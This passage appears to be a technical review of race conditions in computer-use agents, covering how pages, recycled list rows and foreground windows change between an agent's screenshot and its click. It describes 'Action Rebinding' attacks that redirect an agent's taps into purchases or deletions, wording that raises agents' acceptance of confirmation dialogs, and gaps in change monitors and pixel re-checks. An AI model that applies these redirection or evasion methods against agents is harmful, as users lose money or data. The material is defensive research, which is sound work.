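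All of these figures apply only if the attacker can't tell when the click is coming. A website can't observe how long the model plans, as Jiang and colleagues argue, but its scripts can detect the pointer moving to its target, which usually happens before a mouse click. If the monitor checks its records before the pointer moves, a page that reacts to the movement, as one of Playwright's test pages does, will change inside the residual window every time. The stress tests used only timed changes, so the rate of 0.2% to 0.3% doesn't apply to pages that react to the mouse. A gateway could reduce this risk by moving the pointer first, then checking, then pressing.

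### Changes the observers don't record

Under W3C's draft specification for ResizeObserver, the browser compares only an element's current size with its last reported size, so a menu that moves down by one row and stays the same size produces no report. web.dev's *ResizeObserver* adds that the function normally watches the content box, the area inside an element's padding, and warns developers not to confuse it with the bounding box. Jiang and colleagues describe ResizeObserver as a way to detect when elements move, for example because an overlay displaces them, but the specification doesn't support this.

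An ordinary overlay also doesn't change the size of the elements behind it. The monitor probably caught the pop-ups in the tests because the page inserted new elements, which MutationObserver records.

MutationObserver can also miss changes. To avoid stopping for cosmetic changes, Jiang and colleagues have it watch only certain attributes, including an element's id, class, link address, disabled state and accessibility labels. They don't mention the style attribute, which can control whether an element is visible and takes clicks, but their list may be incomplete.

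The table below is an inference from the specifications and from the attributes they name. They didn't test most of these changes separately.

| Change during planning | MutationObserver record | ResizeObserver record |
|---|---|---|
| A script inserts a banner above the menu | Yes | If a watched element changes size |
| An image without a reserved space loads and pushes the menu down | No | Yes, as the image or its container grows |
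| The page scrolls by one row | No | No |
| A style-sheet animation slides a carousel sideways | No | No |
| A late font widens some words and moves the next link along the line | No | Only if a watched box changes size |
| A transparent layer that let clicks through starts taking them | Only if the monitor watches the changed attribute | No |
| A script changes the quantity in a form field from 1 to 10 | No | No |
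| A button in another site's frame changes from "Cancel" to "Pay" | No | No |

Scrolling is perhaps the simplest way to get past the monitor, because it moves everything in view without adding an element, changing an attribute or resizing anything. If a script scrolls the mail page so that the menu moves down by one row, the agent's click will delete the message, and neither function will have recorded a change.

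The animated carousel would go undetected if it used only a *transform*, which draws an element somewhere else without recalculating the layout. According to W3C's explanation of ResizeObserver, transforms should not trigger reports. The monitor still stopped the agent in all three carousel cases, so probably the scripts also changed an element or a class, or something else on the page changed.

The form field matters most for changes of value. When a script sets a field's current value, the browser doesn't update the attribute that holds its original value, so the monitor has no attribute change to record. An agent could approve an order for one item and submit an order for ten. The monitor would still catch a new price in ordinary text, as it did in DynWeb.

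A monitor that watches ordinary link addresses can still miss a changed link. Arhar (2025), in a report on the DOM Standard, which defines MutationObserver, points out that a list of selected attributes excludes every attribute with a namespace, a prefix that says which vocabulary the attribute belongs to. Older SVG graphics store link addresses in such an attribute, so a graphic could start linking to a different page without producing a record.

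The gateway could close most of the gaps in layout detection by also comparing the target's position and repeating the hit test just before the click. After the scroll, for example, the hit test would return "Delete". The gateway can read form fields directly, but a frame from another site needs its own monitor.

### How often the monitor would stop for nothing

Many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement or an updated counter. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes will cause unnecessary pauses but don't measure how many. The closest large-scale data come from Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS), a measure that Google promotes to website developers because shifting pages make people click the wrong thing.

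A *layout shift* occurs when a visible element that was already on the page changes its position between two frames. web.dev's *Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)* gives the formula for its score:

layout shift score = impact fraction × distance fraction.

The impact fraction is the share of the viewport that the moving elements occupy before and after the shift, taken together. The distance fraction is the greatest distance any of them moves, divided by the viewport's width or height, whichever is larger. CLS is the highest total score for any burst of shifts during the page's lifetime. A page counts as "good" if its CLS is 0.1 or less.

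HTTP Archive's *Performance* reports that 72% of desktop pages had a good CLS score in July 2025, up from 62% in 2021. *CLS distribution* (2026), which covers desktop data from 210,902 sites, reports a share of 77.9% and a score of 0.03 for the typical site. The samples differ, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that pages have become more stable.

A page can have a good score and still be unsafe for an agent. Suppose the viewport is 1440 by 900 pixels and a banner pushes almost everything in it down by 30 pixels. The impact fraction is close to 1 and the distance fraction is 30/1440, so the score is about 0.02. That is a fifth of the 0.1 that a good page may have, but the shift is enough to put "Delete" where "Archive" was. Even if everything in the viewport moved, a single shift would have to be more than 144 pixels, or nearly five rows of the menu, to score above 0.1.

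CLS also leaves out much of what matters to an agent. Pop-ups that cover a button without moving anything don't count as layout shifts, nor do carousels that use transforms. Developers can exclude shifts within half a second of a click or key press, because users generally expect them. CLS covers the page's whole lifetime rather than the ten seconds or so in which an agent is planning, so it can't give the probability that a particular click goes wrong.

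It does show that movement is common, and HTTP Archive's data on the causes suggest that movement will stay common. On 65% of desktop pages, at least one image has no stated dimensions, so the browser doesn't know how much space to reserve for it. The median height of these images is about 100 pixels, more than three rows of the menu.

Besides layout shifts, a change to one word anywhere in the text the monitor watches will stop the click, so a clock that displays seconds as text would stop every click. If recorded changes occur at random, on average once every *T* seconds, the probability that none occurs during *L* seconds is roughly e^(−*L*/*T*). On a page that averages one harmless change every 30 seconds, a model that takes 10 seconds to plan each click would have 28% of its clicks stopped, and would get through a ten-click task without a stop only about 4% of the time. If a person has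 to approve each click and a full minute passes between the screenshot and the click, 86% of clicks would be stopped.

Instead of alerting the user, the gateway could have the agent take a new screenshot and plan again. On the page with a change every 30 seconds, this would take an average of 1.4 attempts per click, which is tolerable. With a change every 5 seconds, it would take an average of more than 7 attempts, or over a minute of planning per click.

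A gateway should therefore be stricter with some clicks than with others. Before a purchase or a deletion, stopping for any recorded change is reasonable, because a false alarm does much less harm than a mistaken click. For a link to a news article, it's enough to check that the link is still at the click position with nothing in front of it, since the agent can usually go back if the check misses something. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a second model could compare the result of each action with what the agent intended, which would require another screenshot and another model call. Because this comparison happens after the action, it could help an agent recover from opening the wrong article but wouldn't prevent it from buying the wrong ticket.

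## Re-rendered pages and recycled list rows

The three DynWeb agents that act on element references passed every layout case because the target stayed the same element and that element kept its meaning. Many pages guarantee neither. A page can replace its "Archive" button with an identical new one, which makes the agent's reference useless, but the agent usually only needs to retry. A long message list can reuse one message's row for another, so the reference still works but leads to the wrong message, which the agent may then delete without any error.

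### How React decides which elements to keep

With React, a widely used framework for web pages, developers write code that describes how the page should look. When the data change, React *re-renders*, which means it compares the new description with the previous one and updates the elements that differ. In a list, it also matches old rows to new ones using a *key* that the developer gives each row. Michel explains that React creates a component for every new key and removes the components whose keys no longer occur.

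Suppose a mail page lists "Contract" just above "Newsletter". An agent holds a reference to the "Newsletter" row and means to delete that message. A new message then arrives at the top of the list. The keys determine where the reference leads:

- If each key is the message's ID in the database, React inserts one new row and keeps the others. The reference still leads to "Newsletter".
- If each key is the row's position in the list, React keeps the elements in place and changes their text. The element that showed "Newsletter" now shows "Contract".
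- If the code generates random keys at every render, no old key matches a new one. React rebuilds all the rows and the reference is dead, and this happens even when no message has arrived.

React's documentation advises against using random keys, and against using positions as keys in any list whose order can change. But React uses the position if the developer doesn't supply a key, so a gateway has to expect position-based keys.

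Keying rows by position can also leave a tick on the wrong message. According to GreatFrontEnd's *What is the consequence of using array indices*, React then leaves a row's local state, such as typed text, attached to the wrong row. If an agent ticks "Newsletter" and a new message arrives, the tick may end up beside "Contract". When the agent then clicks "Delete selected", the click reaches the right button, but the contract is deleted if the program deletes whichever messages are ticked. A gateway should read which rows are selected before approving that click.

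Dead references are a common problem in software testing. Mergify, a vendor of developer tools, describes React replacing a button with a visually identical one between Playwright's check and its click, an interval it says is usually under 50 milliseconds. If an agent keeps a reference for the 6.51 seconds that Xu measured between screenshot and click, there is at least 130 times as long for the button to be replaced.

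In one Playwright example, a script replaces a moving button with an identical one after 2.5 seconds. Playwright detects that the old button has left the page and looks for the new one. This works well in a test because the author has specified which button to press. A gateway can allow the same switch for an agent if it first compares the new button with the one it approved.

### Lists that reuse their rows

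A *virtualized list* creates interface elements only for the rows in view, since building thousands of rows at once would be slow. Android's standard version is called RecyclerView. Android Developers' *Create dynamic lists with RecyclerView* describes how it works:

1. RecyclerView asks the app for an empty row, called a view, and the app creates one.
2. The app fills in the view with a record, for example by writing a name into its text field.
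3. When the row scrolls off the screen, RecyclerView keeps the view.
4. When another record scrolls into view, the app overwrites the contents of a stored view with that record.

A reference to the view survives all four steps, but after the last one the view may show a different record. *Anatomy of RecyclerView* (Shmakov) describes how RecyclerView searches for a stored view to reuse, starting with views it has only just set aside and ending with a general pool. If the app gives its records stable IDs, RecyclerView also looks for a view by ID before it turns to the pool. This makes a record more likely to get its old view back, but a view from the pool can still end up showing a different record.

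In WPF, the Windows toolkit from the earlier Frame example, one setting determines which of the two failures occurs. Microsoft's *VirtualizationMode Enum* explains that the standard list panel discards a row's element when the row scrolls out of view, so a reference to that element stops working. If the developer turns on "Recycling" to make scrolling faster, the panel reuses the element for another row, and the reference still works. Both modes look the same on screen, so a gateway's operator can't tell from a screenshot which one a program uses.

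Rows out of view are also a problem on Windows, because they aren't in the accessibility tree. According to Microsoft's *Working with Virtualized Items*, a tool can search the list for an item by name, but it may receive only a placeholder. Reading the placeholder's properties can give the same "element not available" error as a vanished element. The tool then has to have the list *realize* the item, which means loading it fully.

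Realizing an item may also scroll the list. If a gateway looks up a distant record while an agent's coordinate click is waiting for approval, the lookup can put a different row at the click's coordinates. The gateway should therefore finish any such lookups before running its hit test.

### Which message is at y = 220?

Suppose a message list occupies the screen from y = 80 to y = 480 and each row is 40 pixels tall, so ten rows fit. The user has scrolled down by *s* = 800 pixels. Counting the messages from 0, the number of the message at height *y* is

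*n* = ⌊(*y* − 80 + *s*) / 40⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. At y = 220 this is 940/40 = 23.5, so the click is on message 23, in the middle of a row that runs from 200 to 240. Message 23 is "Newsletter", which the agent wants to delete, and message 22, just above it, is "Contract".

A new message now arrives at the top of the list, out of view. "Contract" becomes message 23 and "Newsletter" becomes message 24. If the scroll offset stays at 800, the formula still gives 23 for y = 220, so a coordinate click hits "Contract". A click through a reference to the row also hits "Contract" if the page keys its rows by position, because the element for row 23 now shows that message. A lookup by name finds "Newsletter" one row lower, between 240 and 280.

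Some lists avoid this visible jump by adding the height of the new row to the scroll offset. With *s* = 840, y = 220 gives 980/40 = 24.5, which is message 24, so the coordinate click hits "Newsletter" as intended. But the element for row 23 still shows "Contract" and has moved up to between 160 and 200, so a click that uses the reference to that element hits the wrong message.

The last column below shows what happens if no message arrives, the list scrolls down ten more rows to *s* = 1200, and the page discards rows that leave the view.

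| Way of reaching the message | New message, offset stays at 800 | New message, offset rises to 840 | Ten rows of scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click at y = 220 | Contract | Newsletter | Message 33 |
| Reference, rows keyed by position | Contract | Contract | Error |
| Reference, rows keyed by message | Newsletter | Newsletter | Error |
| Lookup by name among the rows in view | Newsletter | Newsletter | No match |

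If the list recycled its rows, the two errors could turn into clicks on a message between 30 and 39. The message clicked depends on how the list picks its stored rows, so you can't calculate it from the scroll offset.

When the offset stays at 800 and rows are keyed by position, a hit test at y = 220 returns the same element before and after the new message arrives. A gateway that re-checks by comparing only the elements therefore finds no change and lets the agent delete the contract. Playwright's delivery check would pass the click for the same reason. The monitor by Jiang and colleagues would stop it because the text in the row has changed.

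When rows are keyed by message, the second hit test returns a different element, and the gateway correctly blocks the click. How well an identity check works therefore depends on how the page's developers chose to key the rows, probably without thinking about agents.

### What the different identifiers refer to

Tools give elements several kinds of identifier. None of them is a dependable name for a record.

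| Identifier | What stays constant | What it can fail to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| UI Automation runtime ID | A number sequence chosen by the program's provider | That the number now belongs to another record |
| DevTools node ID | One node in the page's tree | New contents in the same node |
| WebDriver reference | One node in the page's tree | New contents in the same node |
| Playwright locator | A description of the element | That a different element now fits the description |
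| Numbered snapshot reference | An entry in one snapshot | New contents, if the old node is still there |

On Windows, UI Automation gives elements a *runtime ID*, an array of integers. Microsoft's *IUIAutomationElement::GetRuntimeId method (uiautomationclient.h)* guarantees only that the ID is unique on the desktop where Windows generated it, and warns that programs can reuse IDs over time. Tools should use it only to compare elements.

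Even that comparison can mislead in a list. The sample code in Microsoft's *IRawElementProviderFragment::GetRuntimeId method (uiautomationcore.h)* builds a list item's ID from a fixed constant and the item's index in the list. If a mail program copied this sample and kept its indexes up to date, row 23 would keep the same ID when the new message arrived, even though the message in that row changed from "Newsletter" to "Contract".

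Developers of Windows programs can also choose an *AutomationId* for an element. *GetAutomationId Method*, from the interface-component maker Infragistics, says the ID must be the same every time the program runs and in every language, so it suits fixed controls such as a menu bar. But it's optional and need only be unique among siblings, so the "Delete" buttons in a hundred rows can all share one AutomationId.

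The Chrome DevTools Protocol has two kinds of node ID. DOM.getNodeForLocation, the hit test described earlier, always returns a *backend* ID, which works even for nodes that the tool hasn't yet loaded. It also returns an ordinary node ID, but only if the tool has requested the document. According to React Native's list of the protocol's events, ordinary node IDs become invalid when the browser reports that the whole document has been updated.

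The protocol can also send events for individual changes, but a tool receives them only for nodes it already knows about (Chromium, 2017). If a gateway has looked up a single point without loading the surrounding tree, the absence of events therefore isn't evidence that the row is unchanged. It's better for the gateway to reread the row with describeNode just before the click.

WebDriver tools identify a node by a reference and get a "stale element reference" error when that reference no longer works. According to the error text in Mozilla's *Element reference is unknown and not stale after a remoteness change*, this happens because either the node's document is no longer active or the node is no longer connected to the page. Changing the text in a connected node meets neither condition, so a reused row never triggers the error.

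The stale element error can also occur when the element isn't stale. According to a report on WebKit Bugzilla, WebKit also returned it for a node that belonged to another frame, where the standard calls for "no such element". A gateway that took the error as proof of a re-render might have searched for a replacement when it was only looking in the wrong frame.

Playwright offers a reference to one node, called a *handle*, and a *locator*, which stores how to find an element and searches for it again each time it is used. Playwright's *ElementHandle* documentation discourages using handles and warns that a handle still points to the same node after React has reused that node for a different component. A handle also keeps a removed node in memory, so a program can still inspect a button that is no longer on the page.

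A locator handles re-rendering well. In an example from Playwright, a sign-up page replaces a disabled button with an enabled one after checking a user name, and the same locator finds the new button. If a locator matches several elements, the click fails instead of going to one of them. However, a locator's reliability depends on how it describes the element. A locator for "the delete button in the row containing Newsletter" keeps finding that message's button when the rows move, while one for "the fourth delete button" has the same weakness as a position key.

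Searching again doesn't help if the search comes too early. Playwright's developers describe a page with an "Apply filters" button that fetches new data and then replaces all items in a list. If a script clicks an item immediately after the button, it may find one from the old list, so they recommend waiting for the server's reply first. An agent that sends both clicks in one batch runs the same risk.

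### Numbered references in page snapshots

Many browser tools for agents now give the model a text version of the page in which every element has a number. In Playwright's tool server for language models, documented in *Snapshots*, a checkbox might have the reference e10, and the model clicks it by naming e10. The snapshot numbers every element in the accessibility tree and adds a prefix for elements inside frames. The developers recommend these references over selectors because they point to the exact element the model has just read about.

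An element reference such as e10 is guaranteed to be unique within one snapshot and valid until the page changes. A gateway should therefore record which snapshot an approval belongs to. If the agent takes a new snapshot after asking for permission to click e10, the approval shouldn't apply to whatever is called e10 in the new one.

When a reference is missing from the current snapshot, the tool returns an error and suggests taking a new snapshot. A recycled row that keeps its element but gets new text may not trigger this error, so a gateway can't rely on the error to catch recycled rows.

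These errors aren't always correct either. *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes an agent's browser tool that rejected a reference as stale for a click but accepted the same one for filling in a field. A reply called this a strong sign of a fault in the tool's click function. An agent that gets such false errors may learn to work around them, for example by clicking coordinates instead. A gateway should judge that click as a new action.

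A Clojure library documented on cljdoc calculates each reference from the element's content instead of counting upwards. If the page replaces a button with an identical one, the new button can then receive the same reference in the next snapshot, while a row with a new message should receive a different one. But the library finds the element through a tag that it attached to the old node. If the page reuses that node for a new message before the next snapshot, the tag may remain, and the old reference would lead to the new message.

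### What to compare besides the element

When a gateway approves a click, it should store what the target element means and compare that with a new reading just before delivering the click. The first things to compare are the control's role and name, which would show whether a "Delete" button had become a link or an "Archive" button. But every row in a list may have a "Delete" button, so the role and name would still match if the "Contract" row had replaced the "Newsletter" row.

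The sample page in Playwright's documentation has this problem. It is a to-do list with two checkboxes that are both named "Toggle Todo" and differ only in the text beside them, "Buy groceries" and "Water flowers". A gateway has to go up the tree from the checkbox to the enclosing list item and store that item's text as well.

It should also store whether the box is ticked. If someone else ticks "Buy groceries" while the agent is thinking, the approved click will untick it, even though the role, name and row haven't changed.

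Comparing the whole text of a row would cause false alarms, because rows often contain details that change, such as "5 minutes ago" or an unread marker. It is enough to compare the sender, subject and date of a message, or the recipient, amount and reference number of a payment. The gateway's developers can write such rules for the few programs in which a wrong click could do serious harm, and compare the full text elsewhere.

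Two records may still look alike, such as two newsletters with the same sender and subject. The best way to tell them apart is by the record's own key, such as a message ID in the row's link URL. React's key isn't available for this, because React uses it as an internal hint and doesn't pass it to the component, so the page's developers have to put an ID on the row separately.

Without a key, the gateway has to find out whether the text is unique. Similarly, in a recipe list example in React's documentation, an ingredient's name can serve as its key on the assumption that no recipe lists the same ingredient twice. Checking only the visible rows of a virtualized list isn't enough, since the second newsletter may be further down.

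The Windows sample in Microsoft's *How to Retrieve a Virtualized Item* searches for an item by name, realizes it if necessary, and compares the name again before returning it. If two items are called "Newsletter", the sample returns the first one it finds, which may be the wrong one, and the second comparison still succeeds. Microsoft's *Implementing the UI Automation ItemContainer Control Pattern* explains that a tool can repeat the search to go through the items in sequence. A gateway can therefore look for a second match, though this may be slow in a long list.

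If there is a second match and no key, the gateway should refuse the click and have the agent open the message first. The agent can then read the whole message and delete it from that page, which usually has only one "Delete" button for it.

If the gateway compares the record, it can be less strict about requiring the same element. For example, if React has rebuilt the page and a fresh hit test finds a new "Delete" button in a row with the same message ID, the gateway can allow the click, since blocking it would only make the agent repeat its work. When two rows appear identical, the element's identity may be the only way to tell them apart, and a re-render removes it.

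## Windows that come to the front after the screenshot, on Android and Linux

A recycled row changes what a click hits within one list. On a phone or desktop, a window from a different program can also come to the front while the agent's model is still reasoning, and the click then lands in that program. The page the agent was looking at may not have changed, so a monitor that records changes inside the page won't detect the new window.

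*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this type of attack *Action Rebinding*. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to write a note in a notes app. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to tap the button for a new note. While it is deciding, the notes app opens a shopping app whose "Purchase" button is at the same position, so the agent's tap buys something.

The notes app needs none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as access to text messages. Android lets any app ask to open another, and it delivers a tap to whatever is at the tap's coordinates. The agent doesn't check which app that is. A tap can also reach the wrong app by accident, for example when a phone call comes in and a tap meant to send a message answers the call.

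Android's flags for covered touches don't help here, because nothing covers the shopping app. A gateway could instead record which app is in front when the agent takes its screenshot, and check that the same app is in front just before the tap. Qian and colleagues don't test any defence, but their attack depends on the agent not making this check. The check should also stop the tap that answers the phone. It wouldn't detect a new screen within the same app, and another app could still come to the front between the check and the tap.

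### What the 100% covers

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents on 15 tasks, such as sending a text message, installing an app and deleting files. Eight of the tasks need one redirected tap and seven need several. They report that redirecting a single tap worked 100% of the time on all six agents, but they don't say how many trials they ran.

The reported 100% success rate covers only the redirected tap, not the steps that must follow it. The rate for whole tasks is a little lower. Of the 90 combinations of agent and task, 80 succeeded, 8 failed, and 2 were impossible because the agent didn't support the task. Among the tasks that need one redirected tap, 47 of 48 combinations succeeded. The exception was uninstalling an app with AutoGLM, where a confirmation dialog follows the tap.

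In tasks with several taps, the attack relies on the agent retrying after a misdirected tap. The agent usually notices that it is in the wrong app and returns to the first one. Android keeps the other app as the agent left it, so the next redirected tap can continue from there. This worked in 33 of 42 combinations.

Confirmation dialogs did not protect reliably. Qian and colleagues report that suitable wording in the first app raised the agents' acceptance of such dialogs from 0% to 100%, but only one agent reached 100%. With a dialog about deleting files, the agents agreed once in 60 trials when the first app's screen had nothing to do with deletion. When that screen had shown a message that the cache was full and needed clearing, they agreed in 34 trials, ranging from 3 out of 10 for two of the agents to 10 out of 10 for AutoGLM. A gateway should therefore ask a person to confirm, and show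 them the name of the app that is asking, rather than count the agent's answer as a confirmation.

Telling an agent to stay within certain apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent then went straight back to the malicious app. Such an instruction only takes effect at the agent's next screenshot, after the misdirected tap. Listing the apps that each task should involve, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues advise, can still help if a gateway checks the list before each tap and refuses taps outside it.

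Four of the six agents read Android's view tree as well as the screenshot. Three of them still send the tap as a coordinate, and the fourth may too, so knowing the right element didn't protect them. AppAgent, one of the four, failed at five of the longer tasks, partly because it couldn't tap a notification. Android doesn't include notifications in the front app's tree. A gateway that searches only that tree would also miss a notification, and would find the app's button underneath it instead.

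### How long the gap is

The gap of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds that Qian and colleagues report is a range of averages. They timed five of the agents on three tasks each, with ten trials per task, so individual gaps could be shorter or longer. An agent's averages can be very similar across tasks, as with MobiAgent's 5.50, 5.58 and 5.58 seconds. A malicious app can therefore estimate when to make its change, even though it can't observe the model.

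Xu measured the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks for testing agents. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. With only ten tasks and a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, the true average could plausibly be from about 4 to 9 seconds. On a simple checkout page, the same model averaged 4.06 seconds.

Newer models still take several seconds to produce a click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, timed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 5.3 seconds for a response consisting of a single click. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, describe a case in which Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash took 5.8 seconds to produce a click. Their averages for the same model on OSWorld imply about 29 steps and 469 seconds of model time per task, or roughly 16 seconds per step.

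| Measured by | Agent or model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Five Android agents | 4.18–15.43 s (averages) |
| Xu | Claude Opus 4.6, ten OSWorld tasks | 6.51 s on average |
| Xu | Claude Opus 4.6, checkout page | 4.06 s on average |
| Chen and Wang | Qwen3.8-27B, one click | 5.3 s |
| Su and colleagues | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one click | 5.8 s |
| Su and colleagues | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, OSWorld | About 16 s per step (calculated) |

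These figures aren't fully comparable, since some cover the whole interval from screenshot to click and others only the model's response. The software around the model also affects response time. Chen and Wang made the same 27-billion-parameter model respond 6.9 times faster than it did in an existing agent framework, mainly by cutting out extra model calls and long histories.

Su and colleagues also counted how often the screen changes during the gap when there is no attacker. On OSWorld, the screen changed in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed noticeably in only 1.2% of the actions aimed at a position. Most changes during the gap on an ordinary desktop are therefore away from the target, which matters for any defence that compares whole screenshots.

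### Three changes on a Linux desktop

Xu tested what can go wrong during the gap on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. In each trial, the screen changed one second after the agent's screenshot, in one of three ways:

- An overlay covered the whole screen.
- A hidden window came to the front over the "Place Order" button on a test checkout page.
- A transparent layer inside the checkout page started to take clicks, and a click on it sent the order form to a different address.

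The table shows how often the change redirected the agent's click, with 45 trials for each figure.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Raised window | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

None of the models had a screenshot of the change, so the differences between them don't show that some are more careful than others. For the raised window, the result depended on where each model clicked. Xu had positioned the window for Claude, which clicked at about y = 247, and its bottom edge was at y = 295. GPT-4o aimed lower, so only some of its clicks hit the window. Qwen3.6-plus clicked between about y = 300 and y = 316 and missed it by 5 to 20 pixels. Xu expects that moving the window would bring the rate close to 100% for these models too. This is plausible, but Xu didn't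 test it.

The full-screen overlay redirected clicks in only 30 of Claude's 45 trials, which is odd because an overlay that covers the screen should take every click. Each of the three tasks had 15 trials, and Claude may not have clicked in the one that involved running a command in a terminal. Xu doesn't break the result down by task.

Xu also tried two smaller overlays on Claude, a banner in the corner and a warning dialog in the middle of the screen. Neither redirected a click in 45 trials. The banner was too far from the target. With the dialog, Claude usually reported that it couldn't continue. Claude must have taken another screenshot after the dialog appeared to know about it, so in those trials the dialog interrupted the task but didn't exploit the gap between the screenshot and the click.

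The GNOME desktop always keeps the dock, the bar from which users start programs, in front of ordinary windows. A gateway can therefore rely on the z-order for a click on a dock icon, but not for a click in the middle of a browser window.

These tests are part of a benchmark with 50 scenarios, from redirected file operations to altered password prompts. But the results above come from three everyday tasks and three versions of one checkout page. They show that the attacks can work, but are weak evidence of how often they would work across desktop software.

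### An attacker who is already on the computer

Xu assumes that the attacker can already run programs in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious application or browser extension. This is a strong assumption, because on X11, the display system in these tests, such a program can normally generate mouse clicks itself and could press "Place Order" without waiting for an agent. Redirecting the agent's click would mainly help the attacker hide, since the gateway would log an approved click by the agent.

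The Android attack is more serious than the Linux one, even though their success rates are similar, because the attacker gains much more. Android isolates apps from each other, so the notes app can't press a button in the shopping app or send a text message by itself. The agent can do both, and the notes app can make it do either by redirecting its tap.

The Linux results still matter when there is no attacker. A software update or a calendar reminder can put a window in front of the agent's target, and the click will go to that window.

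### Comparing the screen before the click

Xu proposes a re-check that takes a new screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the agent used. It runs three tests in order, and any of them can stop the click:

1. It cuts a patch of 160 by 160 pixels around the click position out of both screenshots and calculates how similar the two patches are. It stops the click if the similarity is below 0.92.
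2. It compares the rest of the screen and counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 levels out of 255. It stops the click if they make up more than 0.2% of the total.
3. It compares the lists of open windows, and stops the click if there is a new window whose title contains a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning".

The similarity measure is SSIM, short for "structural similarity". Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average brightness of the two patches, *v*₁ and *v*₂ the variances of their brightness, and *k* the covariance between them, which is high if the light and dark pixels are in the same places. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The standard formula is

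SSIM = (2*m*₁*m*₂ + *C*₁)(2*k* + *C*₂) / ((*m*₁² + *m*₂² + *C*₁)(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *C*₂)).

For identical patches, the top and bottom are equal and the result is 1. If a plain grey area darkens from brightness 200 to 180, the result is still above 0.99. If a different button appears, the light and dark pixels no longer match, which lowers *k* and therefore the result. Programs usually apply the formula to a small square around each pixel and average the results over the patch.

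The average can hide a small but important change. Suppose a button's 50-by-12-pixel label changes from "Archive" to "Delete". With squares of 7 by 7 pixels, the change affects about 56 × 18 = 1,008 of the patch's 25,600 positions, or 3.9%. Even if the similarity dropped to zero at all of them, the average would be about 0.96, so the first test would let the click through. The second test leaves out the patch, so it wouldn't detect the new label either. Xu writes that any structural difference at the click position triggers the first test, but this calculation suggests otherwise. A new price beside a "Buy" button would probably pass for the same reason.

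The second test is much more sensitive than the first. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% of the area outside the patch is 4,096 pixels, or a 64 by 64 square. A change of that size in any corner of the screen will stop the click, but a change nearly 40 pixels square directly under the pointer may not.

The third test checks the title a program gives its new window. It stops the click if the title is "Security settings", even if the user opened the window, but not if the title is unremarkable. It never detected the raised window, which was already in the list while hidden and so didn't count as new.

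### What the 180 stopped clicks show

The re-check stopped Claude in all 135 trials with overlays and in all 45 with the raised window. It stopped only one of the 45 clicks with the transparent layer in the web page, and that was because of an unrelated animation in the browser. The layer changes no pixels and opens no window, so none of the three tests can detect it.

The 180 successes are less impressive because half came from trials with the corner banner or the dialog, neither of which had redirected any clicks when there was no defence. In the banner trials, the click would have reached the right button. The binding hadn't changed, so there was no race under the condition that Jiang and colleagues give. The re-check stopped these clicks anyway, and it would probably do the same when an ordinary notification appeared in that corner.

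The results for the other two models were similar, except for one miss. The agent with Qwen3.6-plus once took 35.2 seconds, and by then the overlay had removed itself. Xu counts this as a failure of the re-check, but letting the click through was correct because nothing was covering the target any more. Xu gives the success rate as 99.3%, although 44 out of 45 is 97.8%.

Across all models and tasks, the similarity with the raised window ranged from 0.41 to 0.89, so the smallest margin below the threshold of 0.92 was only 0.03. Xu also claims a margin of at least 0.28 above the most similar attack, but this is true only of the two averages used to set the threshold, 0.632 for the full-screen overlay and 0.540 for the raised window. The closest cases may have been harmless, because the patch can overlap the window even when the click misses it. For example, a click at y = 350 would miss the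 window, but its patch would start at y = 270, and 25 of the patch's 160 rows would overlap the window.

A more basic limit is that no trial changed the screen between the re-check and the click, so the test did not measure the risk that remains in that interval. In every trial, the screen changed one second after the screenshot and the re-check came seconds later, so the new window was already there to be detected.

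### Video, dashboards and notifications

Xu ran the re-check in 30 trials without an attack, and it never stopped a click. But the sample is small: if the true false-alarm rate were 9.5%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 trials. At that rate, about 63% of ten-click tasks would have at least one unnecessary stop.

The trials also took place on a quiet desktop, where normal activity changed less than 0.04% of the pixels. A busier screen would easily exceed the limit of 0.2%. If a video of 640 by 360 pixels is playing, the re-check stops the click when 1.8% of the video's pixels change noticeably. The corner banner in Xu's test changed 1.1% of the screen, more than five times the limit.

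Su and colleagues rebuilt the re-check from Xu's description and ran it without an attacker. On OSWorld, it stopped 3.5 clicks per 100 steps, or about one per task. The agent's success rate was 67.3% with the re-check and 66.3% without it, and each task took about 5% longer with it.

They also ran it on 49 web tasks from DynaCU-Bench, in which the page keeps changing while the agent works. They used only the first two tests, because a web page has no desktop alert windows. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. The table shows the categories with at least eight tasks, each of which the agent attempted three times.

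| Kind of page | Success without re-check | Success with re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Live dashboards | 70.4% | 51.9% |
| Short-lived notifications | 36.7% | 20.0% |
| Videos | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Carousels | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Games | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The agent succeeded in five fewer of the 27 dashboard attempts and five fewer of the 30 notification attempts. Su and colleagues are also comparing the re-check with their own rival method. Still, a drop is to be expected, because a pixel comparison can't distinguish a refreshed number from a button that has moved. The small difference for videos is more surprising, but perhaps the agent seldom has to click while a video is playing.

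### Choosing again after a stopped click

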